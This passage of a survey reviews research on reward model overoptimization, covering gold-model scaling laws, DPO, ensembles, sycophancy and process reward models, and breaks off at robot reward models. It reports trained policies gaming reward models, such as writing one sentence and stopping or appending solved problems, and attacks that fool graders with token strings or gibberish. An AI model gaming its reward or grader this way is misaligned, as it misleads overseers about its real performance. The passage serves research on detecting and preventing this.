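The independence from a test distribution is harder to keep in practice. Computing a STARC distance exactly requires both rewards for every possible transition, and for an exam grader, nobody has the true reward of every possible answer. In larger environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. When Skalse and colleagues did so for a simulated robot arm, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between opposite ones. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, but such a sample could also miss a false positive as rare as the grader's.

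STARC defines regret as a worst case over all pairs of policies. A large STARC distance between the learned and true rewards guarantees that the learned reward badly misorders some pair, but training may never come near either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might lead to more permissive measures.

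## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimized harder?

The proofs about best-of-n and KL penalties establish how badly a reward model could fail. Researchers test how real ones behave by optimizing policies against a single reward model at a range of strengths and measuring the true reward at each.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judges to measure true quality. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained several policies against it with different KL penalties. The judges compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call it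 overoptimization when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

The final reward models from the same project did well on many perturbed summaries. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The model did worse when a human edit improved a summary by shortening it. It scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred that version 76% of the time. The overoptimized policies had used an earlier reward model, so the project did not test any single reward model with both perturbed summaries and heavy optimization.

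### The gold-model experiment

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a policy, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

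One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, best-of-10 returned "A sponge" and best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado. The reward model scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge answer 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the average gold score is close to

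$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Gold scores are measured in standard deviations, with the initial policy's average set to 0. In the best-of-n formula, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain per unit shrinks as $d$ increases. This $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, at a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$.

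With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, true quality peaks at $d = 2$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 candidates to reach.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

Ten candidates give more than four fifths of the best possible gain. Because the curve is a parabola in $d$, stopping at half the ideal distance or overshooting it by half loses a quarter of the gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early.

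The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain at $d = 1$, and the average gain per unit of $d$ drops by $\beta$ each time $d$ grows by a factor of $e$. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 nats, with a gold score of 0.90.

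Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran best-of-60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned score. It kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer watching only that score would see no sign that true quality had peaked.

They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart by itself would slow the rise of the gold score but not reverse it.

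### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was almost the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. The formula is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example above moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 nats and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

More comparisons also helped, but only beyond about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686. Going through those comparisons four times lowered the loss to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

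Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of data, and they found weak evidence for this. The held-out pairs were ordinary samples from a policy, so the finding gives some support to random testing. It applies to reward models that share an architecture, a source of labels and a training method, and it doesn't show the KL divergence at which any of them will start to fail.

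The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between learned and gold scores.

Policies trained with a KL penalty reached the same gold score at a given KL divergence as policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like stopping early. It also widened the gap between learned and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

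KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. When gold score was plotted against learned score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score.

Another option is to collect fresh labels and train a new reward model as the policy changes. The formula implies that splitting a run into $k$ equal stages adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same at each stage and the stages' distances sum to $d$. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$ and a peak at $d = 4.5$, four stages would add 1.2. Gao and colleagues derived this but didn't test it.

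Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, still describe overoptimization as a persistent problem. They consider full retraining at every step too resource-intensive, so they update only a small part of the reward model, which also takes the policy's internal states as input. Their method needs no new human labels because it builds each comparison from the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. These comparisons therefore can't correct the reward model when it scores a bad answer highest.

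### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the exponential tilt in reverse, writing the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{init}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves

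$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The policy is now also its own reward model. A small $\beta$ lets it move very far. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 1.5 between two answers requires the ratio of their probabilities to change by a factor of about 3 million.

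*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven values of $\beta$ each, and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as in the gold-model experiment. Policies with a loose KL constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest models declined soonest, while the largest IPO model hardly declined.

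The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a parabola in $d$ did about equally well. Rafailov and colleagues also checked how accurately each policy's implied reward ordered the preference pairs. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the win rate.

These methods never score a fresh answer during training, so the policy doesn't search for errors as it does under PPO. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that very different policies can minimize the loss. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its output evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third answer, which doesn't appear in any comparison.

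### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, it should be harder for a policy to exploit several at once. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five panda graders score the paragraph about bears 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all score a correct answer between 0.6 and 0.8. The paragraph wins if we compare mean scores, 0.8 to 0.7. It loses if we compare the lowest scores, 0.1 to 0.6, or if we subtract half the variance from each mean, which lowers the paragraph's score to 0.19. But if all five graders give the paragraph 3.0, it wins under all three rules.

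Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With the two cautious rules, the gold score did not decline up to best-of-12,500, but with the mean it did decline when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

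Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and trained five reward models from each copy. On held-out Reddit comparisons, the 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so a random test would hardly distinguish them. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

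Ensembles built across pretraining runs worked best. In best-of-64 on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the initial policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85% for a single reward model. Under reinforcement learning, true quality often declined with single reward models but rarely with the more varied ensembles.

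Some failures persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was human preference, and became short and left out numbers when it was factual consistency. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these patterns, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

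The labels probably explain part of the difference between the two papers. Coste and colleagues added random errors to their labels, which averaging or caution can deal with. But people have consistent tastes, such as the slight preference for longer summaries in the Reddit data, and every reward model trained on their choices can exaggerate those tastes in the same way.

### How far is it safe to go?

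Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

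$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two limits have separate causes. A policy within $K$ nats of the initial one can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much information it gets from training. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. They give no information about any other answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average.

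Moving further than about $\log(pM)$ nats therefore gains nothing. Each doubling of the data raises this limit by about 0.69 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 6. The rule can be used to decide how fast the KL budget should grow with the data, but not how large it should be, because nobody knows $p$ for a real task. The bound alone also doesn't predict a decline in true quality. The proof uses an ideal reward model that gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. With that model, extra optimization would, on average, neither improve true quality nor reduce it. A decline requires a reward model that overrates answers about which the comparisons provide little information.

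Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the best gold score over all n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well, and both fitted far better than $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$.

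These fits support the predicted height of the peak. The paper did not fit the peak's position, which a developer needs to choose a KL budget, and best-of-8,192 sampling goes no further than 8 nats. The experiments also involved no policy training or human labels.

### The blind spots of a gold model

Models judged the outputs in all these experiments, apart from the human comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. A gold model is itself a learned reward model, so it may score heavily optimized answers incorrectly. In the riddle experiment, best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given the sponge answer.

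Such errors could bias the curves in either direction. The curves will understate the damage if the gold model shares the small model's mistakes, and overstate it if the gold model gives low scores to good answers merely because they are unusual.

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the same policies with two models: a large reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those data. Under reinforcement learning, the decline in quality was larger when PaLM-2 was the judge. This suggests that a judge trained on the same data as the reward model understates overoptimization, at least on those tasks. The 2020 results from human judges also make it unlikely that the decline is just an effect of using models as judges.

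Human judges have blind spots too. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiment leaves out all such gaps between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Questions with known answers

Factual questions avoid part of this problem, because the right answer doesn't depend on a judge's taste. Shapira and colleagues took questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user stated a mistaken belief, and in others the user objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score than the correcting ones.

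They then split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-n with a separate policy. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's error more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. A policy trained with PPO also became more sycophantic overall.

The 128 responses per prompt were random failures and corrections, since nobody had selected them by score. This random test predicted the effect of optimization because the testers already knew which error to look for and compared average scores for that error on each prompt. Measuring ranking accuracy over a general set of answers would have mixed these prompts with the majority, on which the reward model scored the truth higher.

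The experiment shows, by a standard independent of any reward model, that some of the damage is real. But it covers only one kind of error and doesn't trace how overall correctness rises and falls. Training against process reward models on problems with checkable answers comes closer to measuring this.

Shapira and colleagues trace the cause to the comparisons. A reward model that fits people's preferences perfectly scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring the agreeing answer is positive. For example, if people prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.1, so the reward model will slightly favour correction even though agreement wins most comparisons.

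They also derive the smallest repair that stops optimization from increasing sycophancy, in the sense that the policy stays as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief. For a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the amount is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\},$$

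with both averages taken over the initial policy's answers. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested this repair in training. It needs a detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy optimized against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors as well.

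## When one reward model gets both kinds of test, do the verdicts agree?

Most of the experiments so far did not test the reward model on spoiled answers before optimizing a policy against it. Tiwari and colleagues ran both kinds of test on process reward models for mathematics. They used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM in two sizes, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. For the Skywork models, which estimate the chance of success, a solution's score is the score of its last step. For the Qwen model, which is meant to detect the first error, it is the lowest score of any step.

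Only the Qwen model went through all three tests: edited solutions, a search for token strings that raise the score, and a policy trained to maximize the score. The larger Skywork model was tested with the edits and the smaller one with a trained policy, so any difference between those two results may partly reflect model size.

### Edited solutions

The edits form a benchmark called PRM-BiasBench. It extends ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions in which people marked the first error. GPT-4o edited the solutions or their questions in eight ways and checked that each edit had the intended effect. People reviewed the pairs in which the original and edited versions' scores differed by more than 0.5. The table gives the average change in score, where scores range from 0 to 1.

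| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

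Rewording changed the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. Breaking the logic changed both models' scores, but unevenly. The Qwen model's average for false assumptions combines many solutions that lost a full point with many whose scores hardly changed.

For unrelated questions, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. But the averages they report suggest the opposite, so it is unclear which model handles this edit better.

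A developer who had only this table would probably choose the Qwen model, because its scores barely change with wording and fall further than Skywork's on three of the four spoiling edits.

### Searching for tokens

For the second test, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. They used the reward model's gradients to find one string of tokens that raised the average score when added to all eight. They then added the same string to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, which the search had not used.

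The smaller Skywork model's average score on the 2025 solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.529 with 50 tokens and to 0.924 with 100. The strings were mostly connecting words and formatting, and random strings of the same length got low scores. With 100 tokens, the larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.287 to 0.245.

Eight solutions are enough to show a jump of 0.62, but changes of about 0.05 could easily be noise. The Qwen result is also weak evidence of resistance, because the search may simply have been poor. On the 2024 solutions that the search used, the Qwen model's average score was 0.658 without added tokens, and the best string of 100 tokens lowered it to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that taking the lowest step score protects the model, because raising one step's score lowers the scores of other steps.

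### Training a policy

For the third test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the 2024 problems, with the reward model's score as the only reward. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the language model writes several answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Against the smaller Skywork model, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Against the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a reward model that checks for errors gives it the maximum reward.

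The model that resisted the token search therefore failed completely under policy training. The token search had to raise a flawed solution's score by adding tokens to it, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. None of the eight edits shortens a solution to its opening line either, but a tester who thought of that edit could have found the failure without training anything.

A year's AIME papers contain 30 problems, so 3–4% accuracy is about one problem. The policy could solve almost none of them when training began, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The runs show that reward can rise to its maximum without any gain in accuracy, but we can't tell from them how much accuracy a more capable policy would lose.

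### Rewording the policy's solutions

Tiwari and colleagues then asked how much of the reward gained against the smaller Skywork model came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the policy had gained reward through better reasoning, rewording should not change the reward.

The initial policy's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average by 0.169, to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. The other 57% came from whatever features raise the reward model's score and survive rewording. Those features may not reflect better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%.

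Rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, about an eighth as much as it lowered those of the optimized policy's solutions. Part of the difference may be due to model size, because the 0.02 figure comes from the larger Skywork model. But optimization should produce a difference in this direction. A reward model may give high scores to a few phrases that seldom occur in ordinary solutions, so rewording those solutions has little effect on the average. Once a policy has learned to use the phrases in every solution, rewording removes them throughout and lowers the average more.

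### How the step scores are combined

The edits also make the Qwen model look better at handling style than it is. Tiwari and colleagues changed the wording inside steps, whereas *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), which has a benchmark of 4,687 solutions, added whole steps that restated or rechecked earlier work. These additions don't change whether an answer is correct, yet they raised the Qwen model's score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, was more sensitive to the order of the steps. Reordering them raised its score by more than a tenth in 32.8% of cases.

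Whether extra steps help depends on how the step scores are combined. If a solution has $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$, and someone appends $m$ steps with average score $\bar u$, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Appending five steps that average 0.95 to a five-step solution that averages 0.70 raises its mean score to 0.825, even if its answer is wrong, but it can't raise the solution's lowest step score.

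Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, tested both rules, averaging the step scores and taking the lowest, on the same Qwen model. They started from correct solutions to school-level word problems, changed the answer to a wrong one, and used the model's scores to search for further edits that made the wrong solution score higher than the correct original. With the average, the search found 44 such cases, and the largest gain was 0.294. With the lowest score, it found one. On harder problems the counts were 41 and 19, but with the lowest score no gain exceeded about 0.02.

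The rule for combining step scores changes which failures earn a high reward. Averaging rewards padding, while taking the minimum favours writing very little, because extra steps can never raise the minimum. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the minimum ended up writing very little.

Shihab and Afrin also report a result that favours random testing. They used five types of edit in five sizes, giving 25 combinations. With the same 45 attempts per solution, random edits exposed failures in 48% of the combinations and the guided search in 40%. A search that pursued only the largest gain exposed failures in 12%. Random attempts soon cover a set of edits this small, so the scores are hardly needed as a guide, but they matter more when the policy can write anything.

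### Agreement under weak optimization, disagreement under strong

Two reward models can also perform equally on one optimizer test and differently on another. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two process reward models from the same base model on the same solutions. One learned from human labels of the first wrong step, while the other learned without labels, from the base model's own probabilities that each step was correct.

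Under best-of-8, the labelled model picked correct answers 60.0% of the time and the unlabelled model 60.1%, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 moves at most 1.2 nats from the initial policy. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained policies on each model's scores, combining the step scores by an approximate minimum and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.001. With a 7-billion-parameter policy specialized in mathematics, training on the labelled model's scores collapsed within 50 iterations. Training on the unlabelled model's scores ran for all 532 iterations with no sign of reward hacking, and the resulting policy solved 82.9% of one benchmark, compared with 80.1% for a policy rewarded for correct final answers.

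With a general-purpose policy of the same size, both reward models failed, at around iterations 30 and 100. Against the labelled model, the policy wrote empty or nearly empty answers, which scored about 0.65. Against the unlabelled one, it wrote a correct first step and stopped, and one such answer scored 0.98. So a reward model that gets through a full training run with one policy can still fail with another.

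Gadetsky and colleagues traced part of the difference to the labels. They trained a third reward model with ordinary supervised learning, but on labels that the unlabelled model had produced. The empty answers disappeared, but the policy still learned to exploit this third model by writing its entire solution as a single step.

*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a different exploit, against reward models that write out a judgement before giving a score. The policy attempted the problem and then appended another, already solved problem, and the reward model gave the whole answer full marks. With two of the reward models, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. With a third, which judged only outcomes, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed, so a test that ended at step 300 would have missed the failure.

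### Random gibberish and trained gibberish

The gap between random and optimizer-found failures is widest for text that no reader would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked two general-purpose reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. One is built on Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2, and the other is built on Qwen3.

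The attacker is a language model whose output passes through a fixed substitution that replaces each token with a different one. In one version, the attacker produces token numbers using one vocabulary, and the reward model reads them using another. In the other, the two models share a vocabulary, and a random shuffle of it determines the substitutions. Both versions turn an ordinary sentence into gibberish. The reward model scores the gibberish, and GRPO trains the attacker to raise that score. The attacker doesn't need access to the reward model's gradients or internals.

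Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 real user prompts and tested on 100 others, with eight outputs for each. They compared the attacks with strings of 2,048 random tokens and with answers from GPT-5. The two reward models use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Text | Llama-based: mean score | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based: mean score | Beats GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
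| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Attack across vocabularies | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

In the random-token test alone, both reward models seem to recognize gibberish. For the Llama-based model, none of the 800 random strings outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. By the $3/N$ rule, the rate at which random strings do so is below about 0.4%. Even if the true rate were far lower, there could still be an enormous number of high-scoring strings among all possible sequences of 2,048 tokens.

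The substitution alone doesn't explain the high scores. Before training, the shuffled-vocabulary attacker averaged −18.15 against the Llama-based model, and only 1.1% of its outputs beat GPT-5. Training raised the average to +43.78 while the substitution stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues also cut the outputs of the cross-vocabulary attack to different lengths. The shortest pieces had negative average scores. The average was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, but jumped above 30 at the full 2,048. A tester who gave the model only the shorter pieces would therefore have found little wrong with it.

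This attack is much less constrained than an ordinary training run. It used no KL penalty, and the substitution let the attacker reach strings that a normal language model would almost never write. Suppose an initial policy gives each of the 2,048 tokens in such a string a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always wrote the string would have a KL divergence of $2048 \times \log 1000$, or about 14,000 nats, from the initial one. With a penalty weight of 0.01, it would lose about 141 points of reward, while the shuffled-vocabulary attack gains only 26 over GPT-5. The actual penalty would be lower because repeated fragments are easier to predict. Even so, the attack shows that the errors exist, but not that a penalized policy would reach them. Similarly, the best string Kwa and colleagues found for Starling was too improbable to be worth using under a penalty.

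### What the perturbation suites catch

Language-model developers seldom test on random tokens alone. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) takes the answer pairs in RewardBench and applies 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some add quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, others paraphrase the text or introduce typing errors, and others are specific to a subject, such as renaming variables in code.

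The ten reward models tested, all among the best on the original benchmark, lost accuracy under most transformations, and some fell below chance. The classifier-type model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

One of the largest failures came from a flaw in the benchmark. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appears in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%, because the reward models had been getting part of their score by recognizing the format. A simple edit exposed this serious error without any optimization.

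The transformations don't depend on the reward model under test, and Wu and colleagues expect attacks trained against a specific model to do more damage. Results from Bukharin and colleagues support this. Their trained attacker succeeded consistently with four attempts per prompt, while word substitution and style changes rarely succeeded with 50. *HARVE* (2026) also found large differences between types of error. Eight open reward models preferred a good answer to a hacked one 67.5 to 84.1% of the time on average, but one of them did so in only 21% of pairs in the hedge stripping category.

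In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) look for smaller changes that accuracy misses. If an edit lowers a reward model's confidence in the better answer from 0.95 to 0.60, its accuracy on that pair is unchanged. The audit therefore records the drop in confidence for each pair and divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether the result could be chance, it randomly flips the signs of the drops over many rounds and counts how often the flipped data give a result at least as large. If 4 of 999 rounds do, the p-value is 5/1000.

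The audit covers ten kinds of edit, including typing errors, irrelevant web links, synonyms and translation. In ordinary conversation, more than four in five of the 26 reward models lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one kind of edit. Synonyms and translation affected the models most.

Two of the 26 are the models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The Llama-based one lost significant confidence under six of the ten edits and the Qwen-based one under two, so the Qwen-based model was clearly more robust in the audit. The gibberish attacks succeeded about equally often on both. Across vocabularies, the attack beat GPT-5 97.6% of the time on the Llama-based model and 97.9% on the Qwen-based one. With the shuffled vocabulary, the success rates were 100% and 92.9%, a small difference in the same direction as the audit result.

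### Where perturbation results carried over

In some experiments the two kinds of test agree. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores. Where $s$ is the human score, the loss for each answer is

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

usually with $\alpha = 10$. On RewardBench's ordinary conversations, the transformations lowered this model's accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 15.3 for a model trained in the standard way. The gain extended to transformations very different from paraphrasing.

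They then used each reward model for best-of-64. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the answers picked by the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons. That model had been slightly less accurate than the standard one on the unedited conversations, at 90.5% against 93.6%. The perturbation test therefore correctly predicted which reward model would select better answers, while ordinary accuracy on those conversations did not. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the paraphrases, so its preferences may have helped the paraphrase-trained model a little. Best-of-64 applies less optimization than the training runs above, at no more than 3.2 nats.

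Zang and colleagues report a stronger link with policy training. They took five reward models that had done well in their audit and five that had done badly. They used each model to train one policy on clean data and another on data containing the same kinds of edit as the audit, and GPT-4o compared the two policies. The policy trained on edited data tended to win less often when its reward model had done worse in the audit, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

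Choosing reward models from the two ends of the scale tends to raise a correlation, and ten is a small sample. The audit also predicted only how much the edits would disturb training that contained those same edits, which is narrower than predicting whether a reward model will survive optimization. Each policy competed only with another policy trained on the same reward model, so both could have learned to exploit the same error without affecting the win rate.

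## Do artificial bad trajectories stand in for a robot's own failures?

A language model can write thousands of bad answers in an hour at almost no cost. A robot has to physically carry out each failure, which takes time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that developers also tend to discard the failures they do get, because most robot policies learn by imitating good demonstrations. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used public collection, holds about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and almost all of them show successful attempts.

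Developers of robot reward models make many of their bad trajectories from good ones, and they use these artificial failures in both training and testing. If the training and test sets contain the same kinds of failure, a good test result may be weak evidence that the model will recognize the failures a policy produces.

### Making failures out of successes

A robot reward model usually takes a video and a written instruction, and outputs a progress score or a probability of success. Many recent ones build on vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images.

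*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays part of a successful video backwards. If the video reverses for a few frames after a robot picks up a cup, the robot seems to drop it. In a successful video of $T$ frames, the target score at frame $t$ is $t/T$. If the video reverses at frame $i$, the target $t$ frames later is $(i-t)/T$. For example, if a 100-frame video runs forward to frame 60 and then backward for 20 frames, the target rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.40. The training data also include videos of unrelated tasks, with a target of zero.

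Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, keep the video and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a complete failure if the instruction was to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf. Language models write the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects examples whose scores don't fit the video. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, so that they end before the robot finishes. The two methods produced 54,135 examples, scored from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion.

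*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains its reward model partly on comparisons between two videos. Some pairs contrast a success with a real failure at the same task. Others contrast a forward video with a rewound one, or show two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them. A comparison only requires knowing which video is better, so the model can learn from failed attempts without anyone scoring them frame by frame.

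### What the artificial failures improve

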